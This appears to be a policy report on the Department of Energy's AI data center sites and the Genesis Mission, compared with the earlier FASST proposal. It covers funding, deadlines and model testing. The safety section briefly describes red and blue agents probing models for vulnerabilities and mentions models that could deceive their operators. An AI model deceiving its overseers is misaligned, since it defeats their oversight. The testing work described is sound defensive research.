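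These are forecasts about unbuilt plants. The promise is harder to keep in the early years if a data center opens before its power plant. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and will run mainly on the existing grid. Forster reported OpenAI's assurance that SB Energy, not other customers, would pay for all grid upgrades and new transmission lines.

Under the county's proposed terms for the Ohio project, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the company would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 buildings. Only $120 million of that would be due whether or not any building is operating.

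Water is the bigger complaint at Savannah River. DOE's project is one of 12 data center developments planned in the river basin, according to *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026). Many new data centers recirculate their cooling water, which reduces direct use but requires more electricity, and power plants use water too. Academic experts cited by Van Brimmer estimate the planned facilities would consume at least 20 million gallons a day. Tonya Bonitatibus, who runs the conservation group Savannah Riverkeeper, said of the water needed to generate power, "I'm not sure where they think the water is going to come from".

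The estimate covers the whole group of projects, and some of their electricity will come from plants elsewhere, so it can't be used to determine how much water Amentum's project would use. Water use is an important issue at the site because the project would put a gas plant and then reactors there, but NNSA's July announcement did not address it. In Ohio, OpenAI has promised a closed cooling system whose continuing water use would be comparable to that of an office building, and says it will publish the expected figure once the design is final.

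In Tennessee, the two counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year moratoriums on data centers, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own zoning rules. One of the parcels DOE offered includes 83 acres of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park. Williams defended the site as well suited to AI and other uses, but gave no reason for the change of focus except that DOE wanted to put its resources elsewhere.

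### Who would get the computing

DOE has not announced that the laboratories or public researchers will get a share of the computing at any of these sites. In Ohio, OpenAI has taken about four-fifths of the planned capacity. The Paducah announcement calls the project an "innovation campus" for AI and high-performance computing but does not set aside any of it for public science.

Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, came closest to making a promise. In the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), he described the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease" and a chance for companies to form partnerships with the national laboratories. Such partnerships were plausible because one of the two parcels was right beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but DOE is now turning developers away from that site.

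Biden's order would not have guaranteed the laboratories any computing either. In his *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he said that some of the new capacity would go to small businesses and startups. The order itself only required developers to make plans for selling them computing that was not committed to training frontier models. But it let the government count payment in kind when calculating the cost of a lease. DOE could ask for computing time as payment in kind in the leases it has yet to sign.

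## The Genesis Mission compared with FASST

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order revived most of FASST's technical program. DOE would again prepare scientific data, provide supercomputers and train models for science at the national laboratories. But the order does not mention FASST or use the words "safe", "safety" or "trustworthy".

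### The order and its deadlines

Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the mission within DOE, and Under Secretary Darío Gil is its director. The president's science adviser has "general leadership" of the effort and coordinates the other agencies. This is a change from FASST, which DOE proposed and would have run itself.

Trump told Wright to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six components:

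- supercomputers and secure cloud computing, for training and running large models;
- AI modeling frameworks, including agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps);
- computational tools for prediction, simulation and design;
- foundation models for particular scientific fields;
- secure access to government, private and synthetic data;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can run or assist.

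The order also set a series of deadlines:

| Due | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Send the science adviser at least 20 national challenges | DOE published 26 in February |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify available computing resources | Unclear; DOE was listing its computing partners by late March |
| March 24 (120 days) | Identify first data and models, and plan how to add more data | Unclear; eight data catalogs were accessible by early April |
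| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unclear |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president | Unclear; DOE published a fact sheet that day |

Much of this is unclear because the order does not require DOE to publish anything. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that Gil said teams were on track. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) gives the February date for the challenges, but the list could have reached the White House on time some weeks earlier.

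It is debatable whether DOE met the August deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the July demonstration came after several delays, and that some of the audience were disappointed that it was a video. The video showed researchers signing in once, choosing a commercial AI model and starting work without waiting for a purchase. Those features are useful, but the order called for a demonstration on one of the national challenges.

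The nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, may have a better candidate for the demonstration. It called Aires Tide, a system it took from design to flight testing using AI and 3D printing, the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". NNSA says development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Trump only told DOE to "seek to" give a demonstration by the deadline, so an attempt may be enough to comply.

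### Comparing the pillars

Genesis keeps FASST's data pillar almost unchanged. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), a group of laboratories that builds shared tools for the research teams, does much of the work. According to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), it is developing agents to clean raw data, along with "data cards" that describe what a dataset contains and how to use it. One of the 26 challenges is to digitize eight decades of nuclear research. In November 2026, Gil said that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort", as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

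The computing pillar has produced the most visible result. Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge, came online in less than a year and ranked 14th in the world in November 2026. It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between DOE and AMD, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). ORNL, the Oak Ridge laboratory, says AMD and DOE both invested in Lux. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) lists two more machines, Equinox and Solstice, in partnership with Oracle and Nvidia. NNSA (2026) plans another two at Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips. The American Science Cloud is meant to connect the laboratories' computers, data and experiments so that a team can use them as one system.

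The Genesis Mission's partnerships are consistent with FASST, which had already called for agreements with vendors. FASST also aimed to use less energy for the same computing, a goal the Genesis order does not include.

Plans for scientific models have changed more. Under FASST, DOE had wanted to train its own frontier-scale models. The Genesis order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", such as one that a laboratory team is developing for magnetic fusion. Gil announced in a Department of Energy newsletter that DOE is also working with the company Arcee on Genesis-Science-1, the first of a planned series of models that others can download and adapt. For general-purpose AI, the Platform's "Model Access Gateway" gives researchers access to companies' frontier models. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the approach as combining "frontier industry capability with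 DOE-specific expertise".

Using companies' models is probably a sensible way to do science, because companies have spent far more on frontier models than Congress was likely to give DOE. But it weakens FASST's safety argument, since scientists who use a company's model through a gateway learn little about how it was trained. DOE could still learn some of this from its own open models if they become large enough.

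FASST's applications have become the Genesis Mission's national challenges. The list includes fusion, the electric grid and new materials, along with biotechnology, critical minerals and quantum computing. By November 2026, DOE had expanded it from 26 challenges to 33, with 20 federal agencies taking part, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (DOE, 2026).

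AI agents are much more prominent than they were in 2024. ModCon is building software to coordinate thousands of models, agents and tools at once. In one run on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, it processed 1.4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, with an open model in 35 minutes.

The other addition is the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Officials often describe this as the purpose of Genesis, but it is not in the order, which refers only to multiplying "the return on taxpayer investment" in research. McKenzie (2025) attributed the aim to a DOE press release from the day of the signing.

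### Safety and model testing

The order's security provisions require DOE to vet the Platform's users, follow classification and cybersecurity rules, and check the supply chain. Outside partners must comply with privacy and export-control law. These provisions protect the Platform and its data from espionage and theft, but they do not require anyone to test what a model might do or what it might help a user do.

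LawAI, a legal research organization, noted that biotechnology, one of the fields the order names, routinely raises dual-use problems, where the same research could be used for good or harm. It saw Genesis as an opportunity to modernize oversight. Existing laws still apply to this research, but Trump added no new check on models that could help design a dangerous organism.

Some of the mission's vocabulary could mislead a reader looking for safety work. The order's "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers the annual report to the president on the Platform's status, users, research results and partnerships. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls the challenges "stress tests", meaning tests of whether the Platform can handle difficult scientific problems. In the department's *The Genesis Mission Platform*, "trustworthy" describes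 the scientific output, whereas FASST had used the word for AI models.

ModCon does include testing work, however, which is the closest thing in Genesis to FASST's safety pillar. One ModCon team develops benchmarks that test whether scientific models are robust, reproducible and scientifically valid. It plans to have human experts review the results, and a leaderboard will compare models on scientific tasks.

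A second team works on "AI Security & Safety". Its system uses several AI agents to examine a model that a research team is building:

1. The first agent goes through the model's code, training method, weights and sample outputs, and compiles a dossier.
2. Other agents use the dossier to estimate how uncertain the model's predictions are and to explain how it reaches them.
3. "Red" and "blue" agents look for vulnerabilities, which they try to exploit or defend.
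4. The research team receives a report with suggested changes.

Scientists can run these checks on a laptop, or automatically whenever they change the code. Five of the teams developing models named adversarial evaluation as a research priority, so there seems to be demand for the checks. The Department of Energy presented the system in April 2026 as a set of methods under development, and has not yet shown publicly that the methods catch serious faults.

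ModCon also has a template for model cards, which record a model's limitations, safety considerations and how developers tested it. By April, it had assembled more than 330 cards for models and agents. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for the funded teams, lists nine questions for researchers to answer before they connect data or tools to an AI system. The first two are about what data the system will receive and whether the service has approval to handle it.

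The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* says that ModCon pursues "independent scientific evaluation" and assurance, which the commercial market is unlikely to supply. FASST similarly promised technical expertise independent of AI companies. But ModCon's purpose is reliable science. Its tests might catch a grid model that gives a dangerously wrong answer, and its red-teaming might find ways to make an agent misbehave, though neither is set up to determine for regulators whether a commercial model can deceive its operators or help someone make a weapon.

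None of the topics in DOE's main call for Genesis proposals covered testing models for dangerous abilities. The nearest was cybersecurity for scientific work that uses AI. NNSA is handling the security challenges separately, and the mission's early work includes a project on nuclear security and nonproliferation, so there may be relevant testing that is not public. The commercial testing led by CAISI is a separate program.

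ModCon has one strong link to FASST through its director, Rick Stevens of Argonne, who presented FASST to DOE's science advisers in 2024. DOE selected his proposal for a $30 million award. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*, he compared the urgency of Genesis to that of the Manhattan Project. Some of the earlier plans probably came with him, though his role alone does not show that Genesis continues FASST.

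### The funded projects

DOE announced the first Genesis awards, worth more than $320 million, in December 2025. They included the American Science Cloud and ModCon. The award notice for ModCon is numbered LAB 25-3560, which suggests that DOE opened the competition in fiscal 2025, before Trump signed the order launching Genesis.

In March 2026 DOE offered another $293 million. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger teams for $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE received more than 5,000 submissions and selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) states that selection does not commit DOE to funding a project.

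On October 8, DOE announced a further $159 million for 12 large projects, along with six more small ones. It put the first-year total at 297 projects, one more than the two announcements add up to. FedScoop had put the July awards at $250 million, so the two rounds together come to well over the $293 million on offer. DOE may have added money, or the figures may count future years differently. DOE also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship that day, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

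*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term Trump had ordered agencies to use. Several of the projects still have "AI" in their titles. The new label does not mean they use a different or more powerful kind of system.

One of the October winners, MOAT-Core, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will build a shared platform for designing and running particle accelerators. In March 2026, the Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team behind the project demonstrated how such a system works. A user asks a question, and the software retrieves relevant documents. A language model uses them to write a plan and runs a simulation program, which returns a result such as a computer design for a part. A person then checks the work, and the cycle repeats.

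With the new award, the team hopes to go further and let AI run accelerators autonomously. That makes testing more important, because an agent's mistake could then affect a real machine, and checking that the AI does its job well is a large part of checking that it is safe. The team is also contributing an evaluation of agents to ModCon's leaderboard.

### How much money there is

Officials have attached several large sums to Genesis, but only some of the money comes from appropriations that Congress has passed for it:

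| Source | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law | $150 million for AI models | Appropriated |
| Other federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed by about 15 agencies |
| Consortium partners | $2.5 billion | Committed, in computing, model access and other support |
| White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
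| Senate draft for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $467.8 million | Not passed |

The $5 billion is not a new fund, and the agencies will have to find it in their present or future budgets.

The partners' contribution has grown quickly and stood at just over $800 million in July (Department of Energy, 2026). The consortium has since expanded from about 40 members to about 70. Free computing and access to models are valuable to scientists, but they can't be used to pay a postdoc's salary. The dollar value also depends on how the companies price their own services. Separately, DOE and Japan agreed in June on a $1 billion information-sharing partnership, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

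The Senate's figure is close to the $455 million budget request of 2024 and about a fifth of the $2.4 billion a year proposed in the original FASST bill.

Even that amount is uncertain, because Congress had not passed a 2027 appropriation for Genesis when Wilkinson reported on the negotiations on November 23. DOE and the laboratories are operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on December 11. Lawmakers were due to return less than two weeks before that deadline to reach a deal.

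### Criticism and Gil's replies

One complaint is that the mission's goals are vague. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the think tank IFP urged DOE to define them more concretely and provide measures of success, and said Congress should then provide the money and hold DOE to account. IFP also found that the 26 challenges came largely from existing laboratory projects.

The criticism seems fair. DOE has not made clear how it would measure a doubling of research productivity. Some challenges have numerical targets, but they are not demanding. In the grid challenge, for example, DOE promises to improve cost and reliability by "up to 10 percent", which a 1 percent improvement would satisfy. DOE is stricter with the small projects. Each team must measure whether AI gives its research an advantage, and DOE decides after six to nine months whether the team can compete for a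 larger award.

Another concern is that Genesis takes money from other research. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting funds. But Genesis has no large appropriation of its own, so it has to rely partly on existing research budgets. Six DOE offices took part in the $293 million call. Whether this diverted money depends on what they would otherwise have funded, and some of the same scientists would no doubt have received grants anyway.

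The wider research budget makes the problem worse. On the day in July that the government promoted its $5 billion commitment, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Better tools may not double the output of American science if the scientists who use them have less money.

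Gil largely agrees about the shortage. He told Wilkinson in November that the mission was making good progress but that a lack of money was keeping it from having the impact it should. He had told Axios in June that for Genesis to last, Congress must appropriate more for scientific research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission. FASST's supporters had asked Congress for much the same in 2024.
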